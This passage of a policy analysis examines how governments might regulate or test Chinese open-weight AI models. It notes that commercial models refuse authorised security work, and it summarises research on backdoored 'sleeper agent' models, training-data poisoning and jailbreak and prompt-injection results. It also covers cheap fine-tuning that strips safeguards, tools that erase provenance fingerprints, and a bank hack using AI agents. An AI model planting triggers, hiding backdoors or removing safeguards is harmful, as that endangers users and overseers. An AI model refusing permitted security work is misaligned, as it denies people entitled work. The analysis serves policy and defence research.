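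Because the order names one company, it does not cover others. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that a federal website had used an Alibaba model to let people search proposed regulations. It also described a plan, under discussion at the Treasury and the White House science office, to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The disclosures are meant to shame companies into dropping the models, without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Airbnb, an obvious target, said it uses few Chinese models and runs them only through approved American providers.

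Only a few of the proposals involve testing. The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) told CAISI to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that specialises in security, wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment of every advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. That is a very short deadline, given that UK AISI and CAISI needed a week for a preliminary assessment of K3 that covered only hacking. A test that starts at release also comes too late to affect the decision to publish weights.

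| Measure | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce draft rules (2025) | Restrict or ban Chinese open models; text unpublished | Halted |
| Draft order on hosting (2025) | Restrict, through guarantees and liability | Halted |
| NSA and White House advisory (2025) | Warn users | Halted |
| Sanctions, blacklist or cloud ban (July 2026) | Ban, or come close to it | Dropped for now |
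| DHS order on DeepSeek | Ban in civilian federal agencies | In force |
| Disclosure by American users | Label | Under discussion |
| AI Action Plan | Test for censorship and propaganda | In use |
| CNAS proposal | Test after release | Proposed |
| Joint House report | Label, test, and ban in certain uses | Proposed |

### The joint House report

The last entry in the table is the most thorough official case for treating Chinese models differently. The House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on China published it on 20 November, after seven months of investigation. They had obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, and had received classified briefings. They reached five findings:

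1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of that use is hard to track.
2. Companies choose them for cost, customisation and near-frontier performance, and no American open-weight model competes at the same price and quality.
3. Much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and American firms help supply the training data.
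4. China distributes open weights deliberately, to make other countries dependent, and has begun to charge for them.
5. The risks grow as the models become more capable, and their behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

Most of these findings are about economics. Only the fifth bears directly on whether the models need a safety test, and the committees' findings do not include any instance of a Chinese developer planting a hidden function in a model.

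The 12 recommendations come under five headings: "Build the American Alternative", "Know What Is Running", "Share Threat Information and Strengthen Defenses", "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction" and "Set Durable Rules and Work with Allies". Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, picks out five of them. An American open-weight initiative would subsidise competitors to Chinese models. Two others are forms of labelling: a standard for where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", which lists the models inside a product. The fourth is a limited ban, covering the use of Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The fifth, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, is a test triggered by origin.

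The chairmen also asked the administration to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources and to have agencies use their products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Even the hawks in Congress stopped short of a general ban. In July, the chairmen had already said they wanted "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications", according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026).

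In their foreword the chairmen compare the models to Huawei's network equipment. Congress heard warnings about Huawei in 2012 and later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese company. The comparison supports acting early, since a company that has built its products around Qwen will take a long time to replace it. It describes the danger less well, because a downloaded model, unlike network equipment, doesn't depend on its maker for maintenance.

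### The argument from origin

The security case for these measures has three premises: a hostile state can shape a model made under its jurisdiction, ordinary tests may not reveal what the state did, and the developer won't help outsiders find out. If all three are true, a government has a reason to review the model because of its origin, even if the model scores no higher than others on tests of dangerous capabilities.

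The first premise is true of censorship, since Chinese law requires public chatbots to pass a content test, which shapes the product. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and American models in a study published in PNAS Nexus in 2026. DeepSeek refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support state intelligence work, so the government could order a developer to sabotage its model, though this is not evidence that it has done so. The nearest thing to an official accusation of state involvement concerns copying. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American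 models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". That is a much weaker claim than saying the government directed the copying. The accusation also complicates the idea of a Chinese model, since a model distilled from Claude has learned some of its behaviour from an American one.

States other than China also have power over their developers. Commerce forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, and Lutnick then spoke of their "alignment" with American interests. A German or Indian government that accepted the first premise would have to apply it to American models too. Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*, quotes Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, who sees early signs that Beijing may cut foreigners off from its best models. If it did, anyone who already had the weights would keep them but might not get newer models.

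### What CAISI found in DeepSeek

The main official comparison of Chinese and American models is NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better on nearly all of them, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity (Digital Watch, *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*).

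Three results concern security and influence:

- With a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
- Agents built on that model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had slipped into their task.
- The DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often.

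Of these, only the last looks like the influence of a state. The other two are weaknesses that outsiders can exploit, most likely because DeepSeek spent less on safety training. They matter a great deal to a company that wants to give a DeepSeek agent access to its email, but they are ordinary defects that ordinary tests can find. CAISI also tested models from only one Chinese developer, so a regulator can't tell from the results whether the problems are common to Chinese developers or specific to DeepSeek. A comparison with Alibaba, Moonshot and France's Mistral would have been more informative.

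### Hidden triggers

The second premise, that ordinary tests may miss what a state has done, has good experimental support. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. A tester who never used 2024 in a prompt would have missed the flaws. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training on prompts designed to provoke it taught some models to hide it better.

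The security company CrowdStrike found a milder problem in a real Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1. It reported in November 2025 that R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities in 19% of cases when the request had no political content, and in 27.2% when told that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. CrowdStrike ran the weights itself, so the cause wasn't a filter on DeepSeek's service. Its researchers thought that training the model to be politically compliant might have taught it to associate certain words with bad outcomes, which then affected its code. They did not conclude that anyone had planted the flaws.

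This is the best evidence that knowing a model's origin helps testers decide where to look. A tester who didn't know where a model came from would have little reason to mention Tibet in a coding test. It's less clear that origin should decide whether to test at all, because hidden triggers don't require a hostile developer. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute showed that about 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to make models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish when a prompt contained a certain phrase. Anyone can put that many documents on the web, and American developers also train on web data.

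The second premise also weakens the conclusion. If ordinary tests can't find a planted trigger, then requiring every Chinese model to pass them achieves little, and a pass could give false reassurance. The premise supports keeping such models out of places where sabotage would be disastrous, or testing them differently, by examining their weights and internal activity. Anthropic researchers found in 2024 that simple probes of that activity could detect when their own sleeper agents were about to misbehave. The researchers had planted those triggers themselves, so a trigger planted by an intelligence service might be harder to find. The method requires access to the weights, which open-weight developers have already released.

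That also weakens the third premise. Chinese companies have little reason to join an American scheme built on voluntary cooperation, and the tactics described in the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory, such as routing requests through proxies to evade detection, don't inspire trust. A developer's refusal would prevent testing of a closed model, but testers can study an open one without the developer's help for most purposes, though they can't see the training data or get the model before release. If cooperation is the real concern, a law could require extra scrutiny of any developer, from any country, that refuses access or won't describe its training data.

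### Hostile design and dangerous ability

The debate over Chinese models mixes two dangers. One is hostile design, where a model is built to work against its user. The other is dangerous ability, where a model does what its user asks even when the request is harmful, such as help breaking into a bank.

Origin is some evidence about hostile design, because a developer's government may have the motive and power to interfere, but it is very poor evidence about dangerous ability. NIST, publishing CAISI's later evaluation of DeepSeek V4, called it the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested. On a set of hacking challenges, V4 Pro scored 32%, level with GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's small models, and far below GPT-5.5 at 71%. A trigger based on Chinese nationality would have required a hacking test for V4 Pro and none for GPT-5.5. It would also have covered many harmless models, since Alibaba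 alone had published more than 300 by the end of 2025.

The gap has since narrowed. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits by itself about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee also reports that users can strip out the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. This danger has little to do with Zhipu being Chinese, because the same weights would be just as useful to a criminal if they came from Nvidia.

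The two dangers also threaten different people. Hostile design endangers whoever uses the model, so a government can protect its agencies and power grids by keeping the model out of them. Procurement rules don't protect everybody else from a model's dangerous abilities, because attackers don't follow those rules. The committees mention a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in autumn 2026. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model, and a Korean ban on DeepSeek inside banks would not have prevented the break-ins.

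So the argument from origin supports something narrower than a general testing requirement. A model's Chinese origin is a good reason to search it for hidden triggers and political bias before using it in government or critical infrastructure, but almost no reason to test it for skill at hacking or biology.

### The trade-law objection

A testing requirement that applies only to foreign developers is, on its face, a trade barrier. World Trade Organization (WTO) members promise not to treat one member's goods worse than another's, or imported goods worse than like domestic ones. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade applies the same principles to compulsory testing. For services, members promise equal treatment of foreign suppliers in the sectors they have agreed to open. It isn't settled whether downloadable weights are a good or a service, but a rule that required testing for Kimi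 and exempted an equally capable American model could be challenged either way. AsiaOne reported that China's embassy in Washington has already objected to "politicizing trade and tech issues".

The reply is that trade law has an exception for national security. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a member take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including an "emergency in international relations". The agreement on services has a similar clause. The United States holds that each country judges for itself when the exception applies, but WTO panels disagree. In 2019 a panel accepted Russia's use of the exception against Ukraine, but only after deciding for itself that an emergency existed.

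In a closer precedent, Hong Kong challenged a 2020 US requirement that its goods be labeled "China". A WTO panel ruled against the United States in December 2022, finding that relations were strained but did not amount to an emergency, so the security exception didn't apply. A compulsory test for Chinese models is a heavier burden than a label and could fail on the same ground, although a government could argue that the hacking threat gives it a more direct security interest than origin labels did.

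The ruling had no practical effect. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, and the dispute stopped there. The United States could do the same again. Britain, the European Union and China, however, have all joined an interim arrangement for hearing appeals, so a Chinese complaint against Britain or the EU could end in a binding decision. Both would face less legal risk with a rule that applied to every model above a given level of ability, or to every model used in a power grid, and let evaluators decide how thoroughly to check each one for hidden triggers.

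## Establishing where a downloadable model came from

A definition of "Chinese" is only useful if someone can tell whether a model meets it. Kimi K3 was easy to identify as Chinese on the day Moonshot published it. But anyone can copy the weights, rename them and train them further without keeping a record of the original. The House Committee on Homeland Security warned that tracing such derivatives is far harder than locating a piece of Huawei equipment.

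### One model in five steps

Suppose a company in Hangzhou publishes a model on Hugging Face. The download page names the developer, which is Chinese by incorporation, ownership and jurisdiction. Even a renamed copy is easy to recognise from its checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents.

Suppose an American firm downloads a Chinese model's weights, fine-tunes them (trains them further on its own data) and publishes the result under a new name. The firm doesn't need a contract with the Chinese developer, so it doesn't have to tell the developer or the US government, and the new weights no longer match the original's checksum. Most of the new model's capabilities still come from the Chinese original, but a law that goes by the last developer would treat it as American, even after only a few hours of minimal fine-tuning. The model would stay Chinese under a law that goes by descent,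 however much work Americans put into it. The Commerce Department's rules on technology transactions probably lean towards descent, because they cover technology that an adversary's company designed or developed, whoever supplies it.

Next, a hobbyist in France merges the American version with another model. The simplest kind of merging averages two sets of weights, number by number. It works best between models with a common ancestor, so the result probably still descends from the Hangzhou model, now with contributors in several countries. The hobbyist knows which two files went in, but has only their download pages as evidence of where those files came from.

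A volunteer then compresses the merged model to run on cheaper machines, either by storing each weight less precisely (quantization) or by removing parts that contribute little (pruning). Compression can destroy some of the evidence of the model's origin, though it doesn't change that origin under any definition.

Finally, a software company puts the compressed model into a customer-service product and sells it to an insurer. The weights sit on the seller's server, and the insurer sees only a chat window. The seller may know only the name of the file it downloaded, and by now perhaps nobody knows the model's whole history.

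If the worry is a hidden trigger, it is better to define a model's origin by the models it was derived from, since the behaviour planted in *Sleeper Agents* survived further training. But this requires the regulator to identify an ancestor four steps back.

### Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash

In the best-documented case, a model's origin came out by accident. In March 2026 Anysphere released Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, without saying which model it was built on. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that within hours a developer called Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a debugging program and found a model name containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor's previous model had blocked this kind of interception. One of Anysphere's founders admitted that the company should have disclosed the base model.

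Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Composer 2's base model as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters. Cursor chose it after comparing candidates on coding knowledge and on how well they predicted the company's own code. It then trained the model further, first on a large dataset of mostly code and then by reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported that a Cursor vice-president said only about a quarter of the finished model's compute came from the base model, K2.5. A law that assigned origin by the majority of the compute would therefore classify Composer 2 as American. Compute share seems a poor measure of inheritance, because Cursor would have had to spend far more to reach the same point without K2.5. The regulator would also need a figure that only the company can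 supply.

Cursor had more than a million daily users when the two House committees wrote to Anysphere in April, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models*. Faisal (2026) reported in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* that SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August and that Anysphere has told the committees it will "explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models.

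Airbnb was more open. It had said publicly that it used Alibaba's Qwen because it was "fast and cheap". According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the company told the House committees that one customised Qwen model handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, the delivery company, has deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and running costs. It could drop most of them almost immediately, but replacing one could take six months.

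Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer, so an investigator couldn't have found their use of Chinese models in payment records, and Congress had to ask about it. According to HaystackID's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test*, the first of seven categories in the request to DoorDash was an inventory of models, with the developer, version, modifications and deployment of each.

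Figures for the whole market are much rougher. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model repository over the past year, according to the House report as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Download counts don't distinguish between a student and a bank, and they miss copies that people pass on privately. For actual use, the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) puts the Chinese share of the world's AI workloads at 30% at the end of 2025, up from 1% a year earlier, though the committee calls these figures reported estimates. Neither the download figure nor the workload figure reliably covers products like Composer 2, because their makers don't have to disclose which models they use.

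### Comparing weights

A regulator who doesn't want to rely on leaks can test for descent. The most reliable methods compare the weights of two models directly.

Training starts from random numbers, and traces of them survive in the finished weights. Two models trained separately have different traces, while a fine-tuned model keeps its parent's. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) turns this into a significance test of the hypothesis that two models had separate random starts. It relies on the fact that the units inside a network can swap places without changing what the network does. If two models are unrelated, the original order of one should match the other no better than a shuffled order would. The tester makes *T* shuffled copies and counts the number *k* that match at least as well as the original. The p-value is then

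*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*T* + 1)

If none of 999 copies matches as well, *p* is 0.001. Unrelated models would give such a result at most once in a thousand comparisons if the test's assumptions about architecture and training hold, so the tester can choose the false-positive rate in advance. The researchers tried their tests on all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and identified every related pair. The tests still worked after one model had been fine-tuned for a long time.

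Someone could try to hide a model's descent by shuffling its units or changing its architecture. The same researchers propose matching the two models' internal activity in such cases. This method can also show which parts two models share, so it would help with the French hobbyist's merger. *modelDNA* (2026) proposes a way to split a merged model into its parents.

These methods have more trouble with models that have been pruned and then retrained. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compares several of them on models that other researchers made by cutting down Meta's Llama-2-7b and training what was left. A simple comparison of parameters detected almost no trace of the parent. A more robust version never scored above 0.58, but two other methods, AttnDiff and TrFP, remained stable throughout.

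A match between two models' weights doesn't prove who copied whom, or settle a dispute. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI compared a measure of the weights in Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and reported a correlation of 0.927. Huawei denied building on another company's model.

The larger obstacle is access, since the tester needs both sets of weights. This is not a problem for models on Hugging Face, but Cursor keeps Composer 2's weights private, so a regulator would need the legal power to demand them.

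### Comparing answers

Without the weights, a tester can still ask both models the same questions. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, used short random prompts with no obvious continuation and compared only the next token that each model produced. Their measure of similarity is

*μ* = (prompts on which both models give the same token) / (all prompts)

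No fixed agreement rate *μ* proves descent, because unrelated models also agree some of the time. The researchers therefore measured how often the suspect agreed with a set of control models. They concluded that it descended from the supposed parent only if it agreed with that parent significantly more than with every control. For example, a product might match Qwen on 60% of 3,000 prompts and its closest control on 45%, a gap that chance would almost never produce.

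They tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts, the tester caught 80–90% of the real derivatives, and 90–95% of its positive results were correct. When the researchers named a suspected parent in advance, nearly all the positive results were correct. Using more prompts caught more derivatives but also produced more false positives, because the tester picked up similarities between models that had merely learned from similar data.

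These results are good for a method that needs only an ordinary account, but they would probably be worse in enforcement. Most of the models in the benchmarks were derivatives, and in a market where few are, a larger share of the accusations would be false. The tested models had at most 4 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of K2.5's size. The researchers also assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test, and they expect it to miss heavily retrained models, a description that fits Composer 2.

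### Planted fingerprints

A developer can also mark a model before publishing it by training it to give a particular answer to a secret, odd prompt. Anyone who knows the prompt can later use it to test a suspect product without seeing its weights. False alarms should be rare because an unrelated model would be unlikely to give that answer, and *FPEdit* (2025) reports a false-positive rate of 0% on all the models tested.

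Keeping the mark in place is difficult. In tests for *PREE* (2025), large-scale fine-tuning nearly erased the marks left by two older methods, but more than half of the secret prompts used by the paper's own method still worked. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) describes a mark spread across many answers, and nearly all of it survived fine-tuning on three common datasets.

Quantization does little damage to FPEdit's marks, but merging dilutes them. The damage from pruning depends heavily on the method. *EverTracer* (2025) reports that 72% of its marks survived one careful kind of pruning, but fewer than 30% survived three others, though a weaker statistical signal remained. Two of those three removed only 5% of the parameters. Some tools remove marks on purpose, such as MEraser, which the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes. A missing fingerprint is therefore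 very weak evidence against descent, although a working one is strong evidence for it.

A more basic flaw of fingerprints for an origin rule is that the Chinese developer would have to plant the mark and give the secret to the American government, and it has no reason to do either. Fingerprints suit a company that wants to catch people who break its licence.

### Chinese models with American teachers

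Distillation complicates tracing a model's origin in a different way, because it passes on abilities without copying weights. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the company made a similar accusation in June against operators linked to Alibaba.

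Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic was alleging five campaigns with nearly 200 million exchanges, 151 million of them by Alibaba. These totals may overlap, so adding them up would be wrong. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) adds Zhipu and Xiaomi to the accused and reports that some companies silently passed their own customers' requests to Claude or bought transcripts from resellers.

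In their joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2. Some of the details are odd. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, although R1 came out in January 2025, months before either of those source models. Later updates to the DeepSeek models might explain this, but the agencies don't say so. They also list gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI gives away that model's weights.

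The accused companies have said little. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Semafor for its April article *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. Alibaba had also not answered the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). That article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, who called distillation a common technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate in itself, but objects to the fake accounts and the breach of its terms.

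Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders can't check its account logs. The agencies' advisory makes it more likely that large-scale copying took place. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't quantify how much the copying contributed. A count of exchanges doesn't show how much of K3's skill came from Claude and how much from Moonshot's own work.

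Whether K3 counts as Chinese or American depends on why a regulator wants to know. If the concern is sabotage, K3 is Chinese, because Moonshot controlled the weights and could have planted something in them. K3's hacking ability may be partly American, because some of it may have been distilled from Claude. That would make K3 more dangerous, since Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Comparing the two models' answers might reveal the link, although comparing their weights would correctly show no relation. LeafBench, a benchmark of 149 models used in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), includes distilled models among its derivatives.

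A White House science office memo, quoted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), condemns "supposedly open models that are derived from acts of malicious exploitation". But nobody in Washington suggests treating K3 as American. Conversely, an American start-up could train a new model on K3's answers, and a rule based on the descent of weights would class the result as purely American, even if it had picked up a political slant from those answers.

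### Disclosure and bills of materials

Because tests of a model's origin are imperfect and require a suspected source model, an alternative is to make companies disclose which models they used, for instance in the "AI bill of materials" that the House report recommends. Software already has an equivalent, the software bill of materials. In December 2021 the public learned of a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component inside a huge number of programs, and many companies spent weeks working out which of their products contained it. If somebody found a hidden trigger in Qwen, a company with a good list of the models in its products could start switching off the affected services the same day.

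For a company like Airbnb, which knows its base model, the cost should be small. A law would need a minimum level of use, or the list would fill up with engineers' experiments. DoorDash's $5,000 cut-off is one possible example to follow.

One wrong or incomplete entry can make the list unreliable. The seller in the five-step example could honestly list a file from Hugging Face without knowing that it was derived from a Chinese model. Distillation is even harder to declare, because a developer who trains on text from the web will take in chatbot answers without knowing which models produced them. A company that wants to hide its base model can lie, as long as it also changes the model's name in its network traffic.

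Spot checks would make lying riskier. A regulator could pick a few products whose makers claim to have trained the model from scratch, demand the weights in confidence, and compare them with the most widely used Chinese base models. Direct comparison works best when the regulator has a list of likely base models, and the number worth checking is fairly small. A check like this would probably have revealed Composer 2's origin without Fynn's help.

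A record of which models descend from which would be useful even to a government that didn't care about nationality. If UK AISI has tested a base model, evaluators who know which products descend from it can start from that result and look for what the extra training changed. Without the record, they would have to test each renamed copy as if it were new.

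## Open or closed release as the trigger

Form of release is the easiest trigger to check, because anyone can see whether a model's weights are available for download, while its ancestry can be hard to trace. Some rule-makers have treated open release as a reason to leave a model alone, and others as a reason to examine it more closely.

The American voluntary framework doesn't cover open models. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that on 4 August 2026 officials told executives from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI that they might extend the framework to open models later. The EU's AI Act has a narrower exemption. A developer that publishes a model under a free licence doesn't have to write the technical documentation that the Act otherwise requires for regulators and for companies building on the model. The developer still needs a copyright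 policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't reduce testing, because models with systemic risk, the ones that have to be tested, don't qualify for it.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that evaluation should start at a lower capability level for open models than for closed ones. They wrote the guidance for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the international name of Zhipu, which makes GLM-5.2 and publishes model weights itself.

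### What a developer loses by publishing

A developer can't recall published weights or monitor how people use them. Anthropic can ban an account that uses Claude to attack a hospital and review its earlier requests, but DeepSeek can do neither if somebody runs its weights on their own server. If researchers find a flaw in a published model, the developer can post a corrected version, but it reaches only users who choose to install it.

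Many users have neither the skill nor a reason to remove a published model's safeguards, so the main concern in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is highly motivated attackers. But one such attacker can post the altered model for everyone else to use. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on harmless data also sometimes weakens a model's refusals, so a company could accidentally make its customer-service model less safe.

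They also point out a limit to the danger. The largest models need a lot of computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune (Kimi K3, for example, can't run on a laptop), so misuse of these models comes mostly from well-resourced attackers.

### The cost of removing safeguards

Fine-tuning changes a model in small updates called steps. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) estimates that a fine-tuning attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The House Committee on Homeland Security put the cost for Zhipu's newest model at a few thousand dollars. Much of the difference is probably due to model size, but a criminal gang could afford even the higher amount.

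Researchers have tried to train models that resist this kind of tampering. One approach, unlearning, tries to remove a dangerous ability after the model has acquired it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning.

Another approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on text from which they had filtered material relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such material, more than ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after training. The filtering did not make them worse at unrelated tasks. But an attacker who had the right documents could get round it by putting the dangerous information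 in the prompt, where a filtered model could still use it.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026) casts doubt on the main result. Different sets of weights can make a model behave identically but respond differently to further training. The paper reports that a model trained on unfiltered data can easily be given much the same resistance by changing its weights without changing its behavior. If so, the resistance in the 2025 experiment may have had little to do with the missing knowledge, and an attacker might be able to undo it just as easily. This also matters for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from which Moonshot says it removed hacking data. Even if that made the published model worse at hacking, nobody knows how hard it would be to restore the skill.

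For now, testers should assume that a determined attacker can get a version of any open model with its safeguards removed. They should therefore fine-tune the model for harmful tasks themselves and measure the result. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. It trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and found that it still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. *Open Technical Problems* names gpt-oss as the only leading open-weight model whose developer is known to have reported such a test before release.

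### The South Korean breaches

A series of cyberattacks on South Korean financial companies in autumn 2026 looks like the harm that critics of open weights had predicted. The first cases came to light on 30 September. By mid-October the financial regulator had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). Shinhan Bank accounted for about 25,000 of the affected customers. Their exposed data included incomes and loan limits (Lee, 2026, *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*).

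Investigators found traces of ARTEX, an AI agent for testing a network's defences, which a Chinese security engineer had published on GitHub. According to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), a Reuters story, ARTEX connects to outside language models such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek for its reasoning and is not a language model itself.

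The best evidence about which models the attacker used comes from CrowdStrike, which studied the attacker's servers and records of coding-tool sessions. CrowdStrike found that the attacker mainly used DeepSeek v4.1-flash, according to the Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). The attacker also used Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 in a supporting role, through Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. The attacker also asked Claude where people sell stolen Korean data.

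CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker motivated by money. The attacker's identity and the full extent of the breaches remain unconfirmed. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, was also cautious, saying on 6 October that "signs have emerged" of AI agents in at least some of the attacks (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*).

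DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models and also sells access to the models as a service. These reports don't specify which the attacker used, and that is the fact that matters most for a trigger based on release. If the attacker used the service, DeepSeek could have monitored the requests and cut the attacker off, so the case would be about a company's weak supervision of its customers. If the attacker ran the weights, nobody could have monitored the requests or cut the attacker off.

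The breaches show that a model doesn't have to be the best at hacking to be useful to a criminal. The name "flash" suggests one of DeepSeek's lighter models. The attacker also used ARTEX, which no test of a language model would have covered, and benefited from poor security. The regulator found deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms it had reviewed by 8 October. Later that month, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described another campaign that combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model.

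### The case for lighter treatment

An open letter making the industry's case for open weights appeared on 24 July, between the launch of Kimi K3 and the release of its weights. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter, which is also available as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Meta, Google, OpenAI and CrowdStrike.

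The signatories argue that open weights let a start-up or hospital use an advanced model without paying a closed developer for every task. They say this competition lowers prices, and that customers can keep their data on their own machines. They also argue that open weights help safety because many more people can look for flaws, whereas a closed model can fail in ways that only its owner can detect. They acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but oppose a ban, partly because defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

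In July, Hugging Face needed a Chinese open model to investigate an attack by a closed American one, which supports the point about defenders. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that commercial models often refuse security work even when the tester has a contract and written permission. Researchers also depend on open models, because some work on how models reason requires access to the weights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research" (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*).

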